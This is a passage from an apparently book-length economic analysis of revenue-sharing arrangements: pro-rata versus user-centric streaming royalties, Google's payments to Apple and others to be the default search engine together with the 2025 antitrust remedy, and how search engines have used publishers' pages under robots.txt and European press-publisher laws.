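Suppose two subscribers each contribute $6 to the royalty pool, and one plays 900 streams while the other plays 100. Under the pro-rata rule, every stream earns 1.2 cents, so artist A, with 70 per cent of the streams, gets 70 per cent of the money. The light listener's 100 streams direct only $1.20, and the other $4.80 of that listener's contribution goes to the music the heavy listener plays. The user-centric rule divides each subscriber's contribution among that subscriber's own streams, so the heavy listener's streams earn two thirds of a cent each and the light listener's earn 6 cents.

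Neither formula depends directly on an artist's fame, although the table may seem to show that pro-rata favours stars. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, writes both rules in a common notation. When every subscriber pays the same fee, the pro-rata formula is the user-centric one with each subscriber's contribution multiplied by that subscriber's streams divided by the average. The average in the example is 500 streams, so the heavy listener's contribution is multiplied by 1.8 and the light listener's by 0.2. If both people played 500 tracks, the two rules would produce the same payouts.

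Artists do better under pro-rata than under user-centric payment when their fans listen to more music than most people do. An obscure techno producer whose fans play music all day would lose from a switch to user-centric payment, while a famous singer whose fans listen for an hour on Sundays would gain.

Pro-rata division also rewards fraud, because an account that streams more directs more money to the artists it plays. A fake account that costs $10 a month can return at most $6 to the artist who runs it under the user-centric rule. Under pro-rata on a large service, it returns about $60 if it streams ten times the average. Yu describes how Michael Smith uploaded AI-generated songs and used thousands of bot accounts to stream them before police arrested him. The funk band Vulfpeck instead asked its real fans to stream an album of silent tracks while they slept.

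Yu nevertheless defends pro-rata. At these prices, a fake account makes a profit only if it can stream more than about 1.67 times the average without the service noticing, so decent detection removes the incentive. Even where detection is weak, each fake stream lowers the value of every other stream, which limits how much fraud is worth committing. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes services can tell fake accounts from keen listeners, and many honest subscribers stream well over 1.67 times the average.

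### What happens to artists after a switch

Several organisations had estimated the effects by 2020, with contradictory results. Deezer found that less popular artists would gain. Spotify and Merlin found that the major labels would gain. Sacem, the French society that collects songwriters' royalties, found that hits would gain. The organisations had used different years, countries and definitions, and would not fully share their methods. The French culture ministry asked the Centre national de la musique, a public body for the music industry, to settle the matter with a common method.

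The CNM's *Music streaming* (2021) reports the results. Deezer had about 2.5 million paying French subscribers a month in 2019, and it calculated what every track would have earned from them under each rule. The consulting firm Deloitte checked a sample by recalculating it. Spotify supplied a year of listening data from 100,000 subscribers and ran its own analysis, which supported the main results.

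On Deezer, heavy listeners made up 31 per cent of users but generated 69 per cent of royalties under the pro-rata rule. Under the user-centric rule they would generate 31 per cent. Most artists' incomes would change much less, as the table shows.

| Recipients | Share under pro-rata | Share under user-centric | Change in their royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most-played artists | 9.3% | 7.7% | −17.2% |
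| All artists below 10,000th place | 7.7% | 8.1% | +5.2% |
| Tracks more than 18 months old | 48.9% | 52.1% | +6.6% |
| Five largest distributors | 87.8% | 88.5% | +0.8% |
| Tracks produced in France | 44.3% | 43.5% | −1.8% |

The effects by genre were larger. Rap would lose 21 per cent and hip-hop 19 per cent, because their audiences stream a lot. Classical music would gain 24 per cent, hard rock 22 per cent and rock 13 per cent. A label that released only rap would face a serious loss, whatever the average effect across labels.

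The CNM applied these percentages to the entire French subscription market, worth about €286 million, and estimated that the ten biggest artists would together lose about €4.6 million a year. All the artists below 10,000th place would together gain about €1.1 million, which is less than €10 each on average before the label takes its share. Adami, which collects money for French performers, praised the study in *Rémunération des artistes / étude user centric* (2021) and concluded that the user-centric rule would clearly not improve artists' pay. It had no obvious reason to play down a reform that would help the performers it represents.

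This is partly because many popular artists appeal to both heavy and light listeners, so the gains and losses cancel out. How much an artist receives also depends on their contract. The average royalty rate in major labels' contracts with artists was 23.3 per cent in 2021, according to the CMA. At that rate, artist B in the two-subscriber example would personally receive about 56 cents of the extra $2.40 from a user-centric payout.

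The CNM calculation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour after the switch. But labels might try harder to reach light listeners, whose streams would be worth the most, and services might change their recommendations. France may also differ from other countries. Quartz reported that a Finnish study found mixed effects. It also reported a claim by the head of a British songwriters' group that Apple had explored user-based payments and found gains for some jazz artists. Some big stars would also gain.

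*Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a streaming service that artists and listeners can leave. Subscribers differ in how much they listen and which artists they like. Each artist can stay on the service or sell directly to fans, and each listener can subscribe, buy from artists, or do both. According to *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the researchers expected to prove that pro-rata was bad for small artists. They found that it was when the roster of artists was fixed, but when artists could leave, pro-rata often left everyone better off.

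In the two-subscriber example, suppose A could earn $7 a month by selling directly to fans. Pro-rata pays A $8.40, so A stays and B earns $3.60. The user-centric rule pays A only $6, so A leaves. If both subscribers then cancel, B earns nothing. If only the heavy listener cancels, B still gets the light listener's $6, which is more than B earns under pro-rata. The case for pro-rata therefore depends on whether losing a star drives away people who would also have played smaller acts. In the model, pro-rata works better when the most popular artists appeal mainly to heavy listeners, and the user-centric rule may work better when they appeal mainly to light ones.

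In practice, few artists can withdraw from a streaming service on their own. Most recordings reach Spotify through a label that licenses its whole catalogue, and an artist with a label contract may have no right to remove their music. Taylor Swift kept her albums off Spotify from 2014 to 2017, but she objected to free listening, not to how Spotify divided the pool. The model therefore shows that pro-rata can be the better rule, but not that it is better on any actual service.

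Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023) disagree. In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, they judge payout rules by principles that a fair rule should satisfy, and find strong reasons to prefer the user-centric one. One principle is that when a subscriber changes what they play, no artist should gain more than that subscriber's fee. Pro-rata violates this principle, as the fake accounts show. Much of the disagreement is about whether subscribers pay for the music they play or for access to a catalogue that others help to keep attractive.

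### Attempts at reform

In July 2021 a committee of British members of parliament called for a "complete reset" of streaming and recommended that the CMA investigate the major labels. The CMA opened a study in January 2022 and concluded that November that the majors were not likely to be making "significant excess profits that could be shared with creators", as Music Business Worldwide reported. An artist could expect about £12,000 from 12 million British streams in 2021, and under 1 per cent of artists reached that number, according to NEN's *Music streaming report published*. The number of artists releasing music doubled from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, so more people were sharing the money.

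The CMA also examined clauses in the labels' contracts, including most-favoured-nation clauses and "must carry" clauses, which require a service to host a label's whole catalogue. Slaughter and May reports that the CMA did not expect changes to these clauses to increase innovation significantly. The CMA decided against a full investigation.

SoundCloud, a service popular with independent musicians, adopted a user-centric payout in 2021. It applied the rule to roughly 100,000 independent artists whom it paid directly, so it did not need Universal, Sony or Warner to agree first. Warner joined in 2022. According to *Your Stream May Never Reach Your Favorite Artist* (Calley, 2026), no major service had followed by March 2026.

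Deezer had campaigned for user-centric payouts for years and told the CNM it was ready to switch, but in September 2023 it instead announced an "artist-centric" rule with Universal. It kept the common pool but stopped counting all streams equally. Streams count double for artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners, and double again when the listener has actively looked for the track. Deezer also planned to replace recordings of rain, fans and other noise with its own, which would earn nothing from the pool.

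In the two-subscriber example, if only A qualified for double weight, A's share of the pool would rise from 70 to 82 per cent, whereas a user-centric payout would cut it to 50 per cent. The two reforms can therefore move money in opposite directions, despite their similar names. Bird & Bird noted criticism that the artist-centric approach was a unilateral reform by some labels, whereas the parliamentary report had wanted the whole industry to take part.

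Spotify announced its own changes two months after Deezer. Since 2024, a track has earned recording royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. At the CMA's rate for Britain, a track just under the minimum would have earned its artist about £1 a year. Spotify said that tens of millions of tracks fell below the minimum and accounted for about half a per cent of the pool, which it would now pay to eligible tracks. It also began charging labels and distributors for tracks with obvious fake streams. In Yu's model, a modest minimum either fails to deter fraud or harms all artists. A fraudster can avoid the minimum by directing the same fake streams to fewer tracks.

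In Britain, four years of discussion after the parliamentary report led to an agreement in July 2025, in which the three major labels promised daily expenses for songwriters at writing sessions and help for artists whose contracts predate streaming. Complete Music Update (2025) reports that the accompanying principles also cover higher minimum fees for session musicians and royalties for older artists who have not yet paid back their advances. The labels valued the package at tens of millions of pounds by 2030, according to the UK government's *Government secures label-led measures to boost earnings for UK artists*. For comparison, Spotify paid the British music industry £860 million in 2025.

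Musicians' organisations had asked for much more, including a minimum digital royalty in every artist's contract and the cancellation of unpaid advances after 20 years. They planned a petition for changes to copyright law and said the fundamental problems remained, according to Music Week's *'A sustainable music ecosystem that truly supports creators'*. The minister, Chris Bryant, told the BBC he would review the results after a year and could still legislate. The agreement covers contracts between labels and musicians and does not change how services divide the pool. The CNM's figures suggest that the contracts matter more for most artists.

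The disputes of 2026 have not changed how revenue is divided either. In September, Spotify began testing a three-day delay before free users in some regions can hear new albums. Siddiqui (2026), in *Spotify is now gatekeeping new music to Premium subscribers*, attributes the delay to terms in the labels' licences, with Universal in the lead, and expects the free versions of YouTube Music and Amazon Music to follow. The labels want free users to subscribe, which would enlarge the revenue pool.

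Songwriters and publishers are in a dispute with Spotify over how much of a subscription counts as music. US rules allow a lower song royalty when a service bundles music with something else, and in March 2024 Spotify reclassified its main subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks. A trade columnist estimates that this has saved Spotify $592 million, according to *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says* (Boles, 2026). A federal judge has ruled that the subscription qualifies as a bundle, and on 1 September 2026 refused to allow an early appeal (Insider Monkey, *Spotify (SPOT) Won a Bundling Fight*). A royalty case that begins in February 2027 could decide whether Spotify can keep paying the lower rate.

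### Why the pool has lasted

The pro-rata rule largely meets the four conditions for entrenchment. The CNM traces its origin to technical convenience and to the free services of the time. Pro-rata suits free listening because someone who plays more music hears more advertisements and brings in more money. The rule remained after subscriptions became the main source of revenue, even though a subscriber pays the same fee whether they play ten tracks or ten thousand. The campaign for a user-centric payout won over only one well-known service, SoundCloud.

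Labels cannot easily switch rules one at a time. Suppose A and B record for different labels, and each label chooses the rule that suits it. A's label stays with pro-rata and receives $8.40, and B's label moves to the user-centric rule and receives $6. The service now owes $14.40 out of a $12 pool. To avoid this, it has to move all the large labels together, and some of them know they will receive less.

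A streaming service that changed how it divides revenue could offer a higher percentage to the labels that lost out. But if other labels have most-favoured-nation clauses that cover the percentage, they can claim the same increase. This probably deters services from changing the model, although the contracts are secret and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did not think that changing the clauses would alter the market much. The major labels told France's Centre national de la musique that they would accept a new model if reliable studies showed that it was an improvement.

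Pro-rata is also easy to check. A label's auditor needs to know the service's revenue, the label's streams and the total number of streams. Under a user-centric rule, the value of each stream depends on who played it, what that person paid and how much else they played that month, so the auditor would have to examine individual listening records or trust the service's calculations. Labels already complained to the CNM that services were not open enough.

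Estimates of the cost of switching vary widely. Deezer put the development work at 240 working days, or four part-time engineers for six months. Spotify expected its operating costs to rise by 2 to 3 per cent. According to Quartz, a paper co-written by Spotify's director of economics also argued that the expense could make the reform a bad idea. Deezer was campaigning for the change and Spotify was not, so neither company is a disinterested source. Still, a cost of even 1 per cent of a service's revenue would exceed the total gain the CNM expects for all artists below 10,000th place, about 0.4 per cent of the market.

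The reforms that succeeded were easier to agree on. Deezer's double weights and Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum both kept the single count of streams, so labels could check the results much as before. They also moved money towards established artists, whose labels negotiate the licences. Those who lost money were mostly uploaders of noise recordings and musicians with very small audiences, who took no part in those negotiations. A user-centric payout also needed the labels' consent, but some of them would have lost money under it.

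This evidence does not show that pro-rata is the wrong rule. On the French figures, replacing it would mostly move money between genres and leave small artists earning about as little as before, so its survival would not be a market failure in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. The strongest objection to pro-rata concerns fairness to subscribers. In Deezer's data, the lightest tenth of listeners would direct more than thirty times as much money to the artists they play if the service divided each subscriber's fee separately.

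## Google's payments to be the default search engine

Google gives browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of its advertising revenue in return for **default placement**, which means a device or browser uses Google for search unless the user changes the setting. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. The largest recipient was Apple, which is paid for the searches its customers make and also collects a commission from app developers. App stores and music services, by contrast, collect money from customers and pass some of it on.

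Most of what the public knows about these contracts comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the Justice Department and 11 states brought in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled in August 2024 that Google had used the contracts to maintain an illegal monopoly in search. His opinion drew on internal estimates from Google and Apple.

### How revenue sharing works

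Suppose someone types "running shoes" into the address bar of Safari, Apple's web browser. Safari sends the words to its default search engine, Google, which returns a page of results and advertisements. If the person clicks on an advertisement and the advertiser pays Google $2, Google pays Apple an agreed percentage of that. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a similar contract with Google.

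Google has used two contracts for phones that run Android, its operating system. Under the first, phone makers got the Play Store and other Google apps for free if they installed Google Search and Google's browser, Chrome. Under the second, phone makers and carriers received a share of search revenue as long as they did not install a rival search engine. A phone maker could refuse the revenue, but it would struggle to sell an Android phone in America without the Play Store.

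Mehta found that about half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Another 20 per cent came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google was also the default. The remaining 30 per cent or so began where Google was not the default.

### The agreement with Apple

Google's agreement with Apple began in 2002, when Google let Apple use its search engine in Safari without charge. Apple released Safari in 2003, and the two companies added revenue sharing in 2005. At that time Apple had a small share of the computer market, and it would not release the iPhone until 2007.

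In 2007 Apple wanted to offer Safari users a choice of search engines. Google replied that it would not share revenue without default placement. A 2016 amendment required Apple to keep using Google in substantially the same way as before, which limited how far Apple could answer searches with its own suggestions. In 2021 the companies extended the agreement to 2026. Apple could extend it by two more years on its own, and the companies could extend it to 2031 by mutual agreement.

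Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022, nearly twice as much as in 2020. The companies had kept the percentage secret, but in November 2023 Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, revealed in court that Apple received 36 per cent of the search revenue from Safari. These two figures imply how much Google earned there:

$20 billion ÷ 0.36 ≈ $55.6 billion

Google earned an estimated $55.6 billion from Safari searches in 2022, roughly a third of the $162 billion it reported from search advertising that year. It paid Apple $20 billion, which left about $35.6 billion. The estimate would be too high if part of the $20 billion paid for searches outside Safari.

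### Why both companies kept renewing

In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple chose another default. It put the loss at between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. Applying the same percentages to the implied Safari revenue for 2022 gives a rough idea of the choice Google faced:

| | Google keeps the default | Google loses 60% of searches | Google loses 80% of searches |
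|---|---|---|---|
| Search revenue from Safari | $55.6bn | $22.2bn | $11.1bn |
| Payment to Apple | $20.0bn | – | – |
| What Google keeps | $35.6bn | $22.2bn | $11.1bn |

If revenue falls in proportion to searches, as assumed in the table, Google gains from paying 36 per cent whenever it would lose more than 36 per cent of its searches without the default. By its own estimate, Google could have paid Apple much more and still gained.

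Apple had little reason to leave either. It considered building its own search engine, but in 2018 it estimated that leaving Google would cost it more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years, even if its own engine kept 80 per cent of the searches. The payments therefore meant that one of the few companies that could have challenged Google profited from its success instead. Mehta concluded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the agreements had discouraged investment and kept new competitors out.

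Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a rival to pay Apple to switch, and Microsoft tried. Around 2016 it offered Apple 90 per cent of the revenue from Safari searches on Bing, worth just under $20 billion over five years. Google paid Apple $36 of every $100 it earned in Safari, so Bing would have had to earn $40 from the same users for a 90 per cent share to match that. But Bing had fewer advertisers, and Apple expected many users to go back to Google. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who negotiated with both companies, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would have persuaded Apple to switch.

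Bing also improves with use, because a search engine learns from what people search for and click on. Microsoft needed the default to get more users, but without more users it couldn't earn enough to buy the default.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

Google's estimate that most iPhone searches would go elsewhere does not explain why people keep a default. They might prefer it, never think about it, or have never tried anything else. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment designed to separate these reasons.

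In March and April 2024, researchers recruited American desktop and laptop users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, and 96 per cent of participants did most of their searching on Google before the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups, asked people in one group which search engine they wanted and helped them set it, and paid others to use Bing for a while.

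| What the researchers did with Google users | Who used Bing afterwards |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose, and helped them change the setting | 1.2% |
| Paid $10 for two weeks on Bing, then asked them to choose | 33% of those who had switched |
| Paid $10 for two days on Bing, then left them alone | 66% of those who had switched after one week, 60% after two weeks, 46% after two months |

The first row suggests that hardly anyone was using Google just because changing the setting was a nuisance. When the researchers made people choose a search engine, and made choosing easy, nearly all Google users chose it again, while 14 per cent of Bing users moved to Google.

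The second group made the same choice after two weeks of using Bing, and a third of those who had switched stayed with it. Two thirds of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. A person could have both reasons, so the experiment distinguishes learning from habit less clearly than it distinguishes either from the effort of switching.

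The third group shows the effect of inattention. No one asked its members to choose again, and after two weeks 60 per cent were still on Bing, compared with 33 per cent in the group that had to choose. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because more people accepted the two-day offer (81 per cent) and they had less experience of Bing. But in a follow-up survey, 42 per cent of those still using Bing after two months said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, while 38 per cent said they preferred it.

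Many people cared only a little which search engine they used. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought Bing's share among them to 31 per cent, and offering $10 brought it to 64 per cent. Raising the offer to $25 added another ten points, so roughly a quarter strongly preferred Google.

Allcott and colleagues then used the results to estimate market shares on American desktops, where Bing has about 11 per cent of the searches made on Google or Bing. If everyone knew how good both engines were, paid attention and could switch without effort, Bing would have 24 per cent and Google 76 per cent. By this estimate, preference explains most of Google's share and the obstacles explain about 13 points. If Bing became the default in every browser, its share would rise by 39 points and Google would lose about 44 per cent of its desktop searches. That loss is smaller than Google's own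 estimate for iPhones but still large enough to make a 36 per cent payment worthwhile.

These estimates cover only two search engines on desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. The participants were also younger and better educated than Americans in general. Three of the five economists previously worked at Microsoft's research arm and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation, so their ties are not all to one company.

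### Choice screens in Europe

A choice screen asks people to pick a search engine when they set up a device or browser, so it works much like the first treatment in the experiment. After the European Commission fined Google in 2018 over its Android contracts, Google introduced a choice screen on new Android phones in Europe in 2020. Rivals had to bid for a place on it until Google dropped the auction in 2021. European rules for large platforms have since extended choice screens to other products, including Safari on iPhones.

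Decarolis, Li and Paternollo compared market shares before and after the European and Russian interventions and, according to Allcott and colleagues, found that the European choice screen had only small effects. The American experiment gives a similar result, with a simulated choice screen in Chrome raising Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Russia introduced a choice screen in 2017, and by 2019 the domestic search engine Yandex handled over half of searches on Russian Android phones, up from under 40 per cent. Yandex may have gained more from a choice screen than Google's rivals in western Europe did because most Russians already knew it.

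Choice screens therefore seem to do little for an engine that people have never used. Allcott and colleagues suggest making Bing the default and showing the choice screen after people have tried it. They estimate that this would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off on average. Making Bing the permanent default would cost users the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many would be stuck with an engine they liked less.

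### Are the payments a reward for quality?

Google argues that browser developers choose its search engine because it is the best, and that bidding for distribution is ordinary competition. Good evidence supports this defence. Mehta himself described Google as the highest-quality search engine. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in American copies of Firefox in 2014 and returned to Google three years later. On Windows computers, where Microsoft sets Bing as the default, many people download Chrome and use Google.

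But the quality of Google's search engine does not explain why it pays so much to be the default. If people would switch back to Google from any other default, the position would be worth little, yet Google expected to lose most of its searches on Apple's phones if it lost the default there. Bing gets about 80 per cent of searches in Microsoft's browser, Edge, though this partly reflects who chooses to keep using Edge.

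In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results without telling participants. Participants rated the results worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which was within the margin of error. Google's internal tests, which Mehta cited, also suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Quality helped Google become the market leader, but since then its default status seems to have reduced the pressure on it to compete on quality.

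The direct harm to users looks fairly small. Removing all the obstacles in the model would be worth about $6 a year to each person. That estimate leaves out the higher advertising prices that Mehta found Google could charge without fear of competition, and any better search engine that Apple or another company might have built.

### The 2025 remedy

The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and to ban it from paying for placement. On 2 September 2025 he refused both requests. He ruled that Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal restraints, and that ending the payments would do substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies that receive them. Google paid Mozilla more than $400 million in 2021, about 80 per cent of Mozilla's operating budget, so a ban might have hurt Mozilla's Firefox, one of the few independent browsers, more than it hurt Google.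 Google might even have gained from a ban. If Apple believed that Google was the best engine, it could have kept it as the default without payment, as it did in 2002, and Google would have saved about $20 billion a year.

Google may therefore still pay Apple, Mozilla and phone makers to make its search engine the default. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, restricts what Google can demand in return:

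- Google may not make a licence for the Play Store, or any other Google app, depend on installing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI products.
- It may not pay a phone maker or carrier to keep out a rival search engine, browser or AI product.
- It has to pay for each placement separately. For example, it cannot withhold payment for the default in Safari because Apple uses another engine in Siri, Apple's voice assistant.
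- No payment contract may last more than one year.
- Browser developers, including Apple, must be free to promote rival search engines and AI products.

The separate payments also apply to individual devices, and the judgment treats two iPhones of the same model as different devices. Apple could in principle make Google the default for some customers and Bing for others, and still collect Google's payments for the first group. The one-year limit also covers existing contracts, so the extension that Apple and Google signed in 2021 cannot continue in the United States in its original form. The limit binds only Google, so a rival could offer Apple a longer deal.

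The order also requires Google to share some data with qualified competitors at marginal cost, and to supply them with search results while they build their own technology. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its American searches, and the cap falls over five years. Data alone may not change much, as Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, though they called this part of their analysis speculative.

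### How the order covers AI

No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as an immediate threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearings described them as a potential competitor. Mehta wrote that he wanted to ensure that Google's dominance in search "does not carry over into the GenAI [generative AI] space".

The judgment therefore covers any generative AI product if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics using publicly available information. This includes Google's Gemini app but not a tool that only edits photographs. Google may pay Apple to make Gemini the default assistant on an iPhone, but only for a year at a time, and it may not link the payment to the search default in Safari. It also cannot require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get the Play Store. AI companies can apply for Google's data and search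 results if they show that they plan to compete with search engines and meet security standards. The judgment does not limit what other AI companies may pay for default placement.

Mehta applied these limits before Google had a monopoly in AI, whereas he ruled against its search contracts nearly two decades after it began paying Apple. Contracts that expire each year should make it easier for a new AI company to bid, but the company would still need enough money to outbid Google.

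### Where the appeals stand

The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google had not yet had to share any data by late May, because the expert committee supervising the process had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed the remedy on the day it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In July the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing revenue (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argued that otherwise Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's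 anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replied in October that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law.

The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by 21 October 2026, when the government filed its final brief. Both sides had asked for a hearing to be held as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had therefore not ruled by early December and is unlikely to do so before 2027.

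The payments already meet the four conditions for entrenchment. Google and Apple agreed to share revenue when Safari was a minor browser, and they kept doing so after the iPhone made it one of the main routes to the web. Microsoft's offers, European choice screens and six years of American litigation have not ended the arrangement. The exchange of default placement for a share of revenue has lasted, but the percentage is not left over from early terms like the 30 per cent commission, because two powerful companies renegotiated their contract several times.

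If the government wins its appeal, Google could be barred from paying for defaults. If Google gets the monopoly ruling overturned, the one-year limit and the restrictions on Gemini would both end, because they rest on that ruling.

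## Search engines' use of publishers' pages in return for traffic

Google normally pays nothing for the web pages in its results, though it pays Apple 36 per cent of what it earns from searches in Safari. Publishers let Google copy their pages, and Google sends them readers in return. This exchange took shape in the 1990s, without negotiation or a written agreement, when search engines were small and brought publishers visitors who might otherwise never have found them.

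A **crawler** is a program that automatically collects web pages for a search index or for AI. Google's crawler, Googlebot, follows links and stores a copy of each page it finds. When somebody searches, Google looks through these copies and lists the pages that match. **Referral traffic** is the visits that a search engine or AI system sends to a publisher's site. Publishers earn money from these visits through advertisements and subscriptions.

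### How robots.txt works

Early crawlers sometimes requested pages so fast that they overloaded the sites they visited. In 1994 Martijn Koster, who ran one of the first web directories, proposed a simple remedy. A site's owner puts a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before collecting anything else. A file might contain these lines:

```
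User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /
```

In the first pair of lines, the site asks all crawlers to stay out of its archive. In the second, it asks Googlebot to stay out of the whole site. A crawler follows the group of lines that names it, or the group with the asterisk if none does.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. A crawler that ignores the file still receives the pages unless the owner blocks it by other means. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, adopted robots.txt as a formal standard only in 2022, and warned that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The main search engines have obeyed it anyway, because they need publishers' cooperation and lose little by complying.

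The convention also left it to publishers to opt out. A site without a robots.txt file is open to every crawler, so a publisher who does nothing is treated as having agreed to the exchange. In 2006, a federal court in Nevada took the same approach when it ruled against a writer who had sued Google for storing copies of his work. He knew how to opt out and had not done so, which the court treated as permission.

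Publishers could therefore refuse, but robots.txt gave them no way to set a price. Threatening to refuse also gave them little leverage, because Google handles about nine in ten American searches, and if one newspaper disappears from its results, readers click on another newspaper's report of the same event. The Times of London kept its articles out of Google after introducing a paywall in 2010, but let Google show their opening sentences again two years later. Google also asked publishers with paywalls to let its visitors read some articles free. When the Wall Street Journal stopped doing so in 2017, its traffic from Google fell by 44 per cent, Bloomberg reported. Google dropped the policy later that year.

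### Snippets and answers on the results page

Early results pages gave people little reason to stay. Google then added longer extracts from pages, known as snippets, along with photographs, and from 2014 it often answered the question with an extract placed above all the links. Someone who searches for the boiling point of ethanol no longer needs to visit the site that supplied the answer. Publishers still received no payment for the copying, but it could now replace visits to their sites as well as produce them.

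Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) puts the early ratio at two pages crawled for each visitor sent to publishers. Google now reportedly crawls far more pages per visitor, and publishers cannot keep their work out of its AI answers without harming their place in search. The ratio is a rough measure, because a search engine may also crawl more pages to keep its copies up to date.

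Rand Fishkin of the market research firm SparkToro measured the outcome more directly in 2024, using browsing records from a panel of users. About 58.5 per cent of American Google searches ended without a click, and only 360 of every 1,000 led to a click on a site that Google neither owned nor was paid to list. Many of the other searches were for things like the weather, which had never earned newspapers much. Still, by then Google's revenue depended less on sending people to other sites than publishers' revenue depended on receiving them.

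Publishers of recipes, reference works and product reviews had the same complaint as newspapers, but only news organisations persuaded governments to act. Since 2013 several countries have tried, in slightly different ways, to require payment for extracts or links.

### Germany and Spain

Germany's law, which took effect in August 2013, gave press publishers the exclusive right to license extracts from their articles, except for "individual words or very short text excerpts". A group of publishers, including Axel Springer, owner of Bild and Die Welt, asked Google for money through a collecting society called VG Media. Google announced in October 2014 that it would list the group's articles by headline only, without extracts or pictures, rather than pay.

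Most of the publishers then gave Google a free licence. Axel Springer refused to do so for four of its sites. After about two weeks it reported that their traffic had fallen by almost 40 per cent from Google's search results and by almost 80 per cent from Google News, and it gave Google a free licence too. In 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled the law unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft.

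An example shows why the publishers gave in. Suppose two newspapers each receive 100 visits a day from Google when both allow extracts, and half of any visits one loses by refusing go to the other. If one refuses, it loses 40 visits, in line with Axel Springer's figure, and the other gains 20.

| Daily visits to a newspaper | Its rival allows extracts | Its rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It allows extracts free | 100 | 120 |
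| It refuses | 60 | 80 |

A newspaper gets more visits if it lets Google show extracts from its articles, whether or not its rivals do the same. Google might have paid if all the publishers had refused for long enough, but each had a reason to settle first.

Spain tried to prevent publishers from offering Google free licences. Its 2014 law made payment for extracts a right that they could not waive. Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect, but kept its ordinary search engine running there.

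In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil (2020) used the closure as a natural experiment, comparing the change in visits to Spanish news sites with the change at sites the closure did not affect. They estimated that Spanish sites lost between 8 and 14 per cent of their daily visits, with larger losses at smaller sites. In the German dispute, they found no significant loss overall among sites that refused a free licence, but an 8 per cent loss at Axel Springer's sites.

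*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), by Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal, found that after Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20 per cent less news than similar people who had not used it, and viewed about 10 per cent fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers bore nearly all of the loss in page views, while large ones saw no significant change. Spain's association of large daily newspapers had campaigned for the law, so its main supporters had less to lose than the small publishers it also covered.

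Spain replaced the compulsory payment in 2021 with rules that let publishers make their own agreements, and Google News reopened there in June 2022.

### The European publishers' right

In 2019 the European Union gave press publishers a right over online use of their articles that lasts two years from publication. The right does not cover links or "very short extracts". France was the first country to put it into national law. Much as it had in Germany, Google said it would show extracts only from publishers who allowed this for free, and most French publishers agreed.

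In April 2020 the French competition authority found that Google had probably abused its dominant position, and ordered it to negotiate payment with publishers in good faith. Google also had to keep the talks from affecting how it displayed or ranked publishers' pages, so it could no longer use the threat that had worked in Germany. In early 2021 Google agreed to pay a group of 121 French publications a reported $76 million over three years. The authority fined Google €500 million that July for failing to negotiate in good faith, and another €250 million in 2024, partly for using articles in its AI chatbot without telling publishers.

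German publishers have done much less well under the same European right. Corint Media, the successor to VG Media, asked for €420 million for 2022. In 2023 it accepted an interim €3.2 million a year while an official arbitration board considered the proper rate. The right remains in force across the EU, and Google is still in dispute over it in several countries, according to The Next Web (2026).

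### Australia

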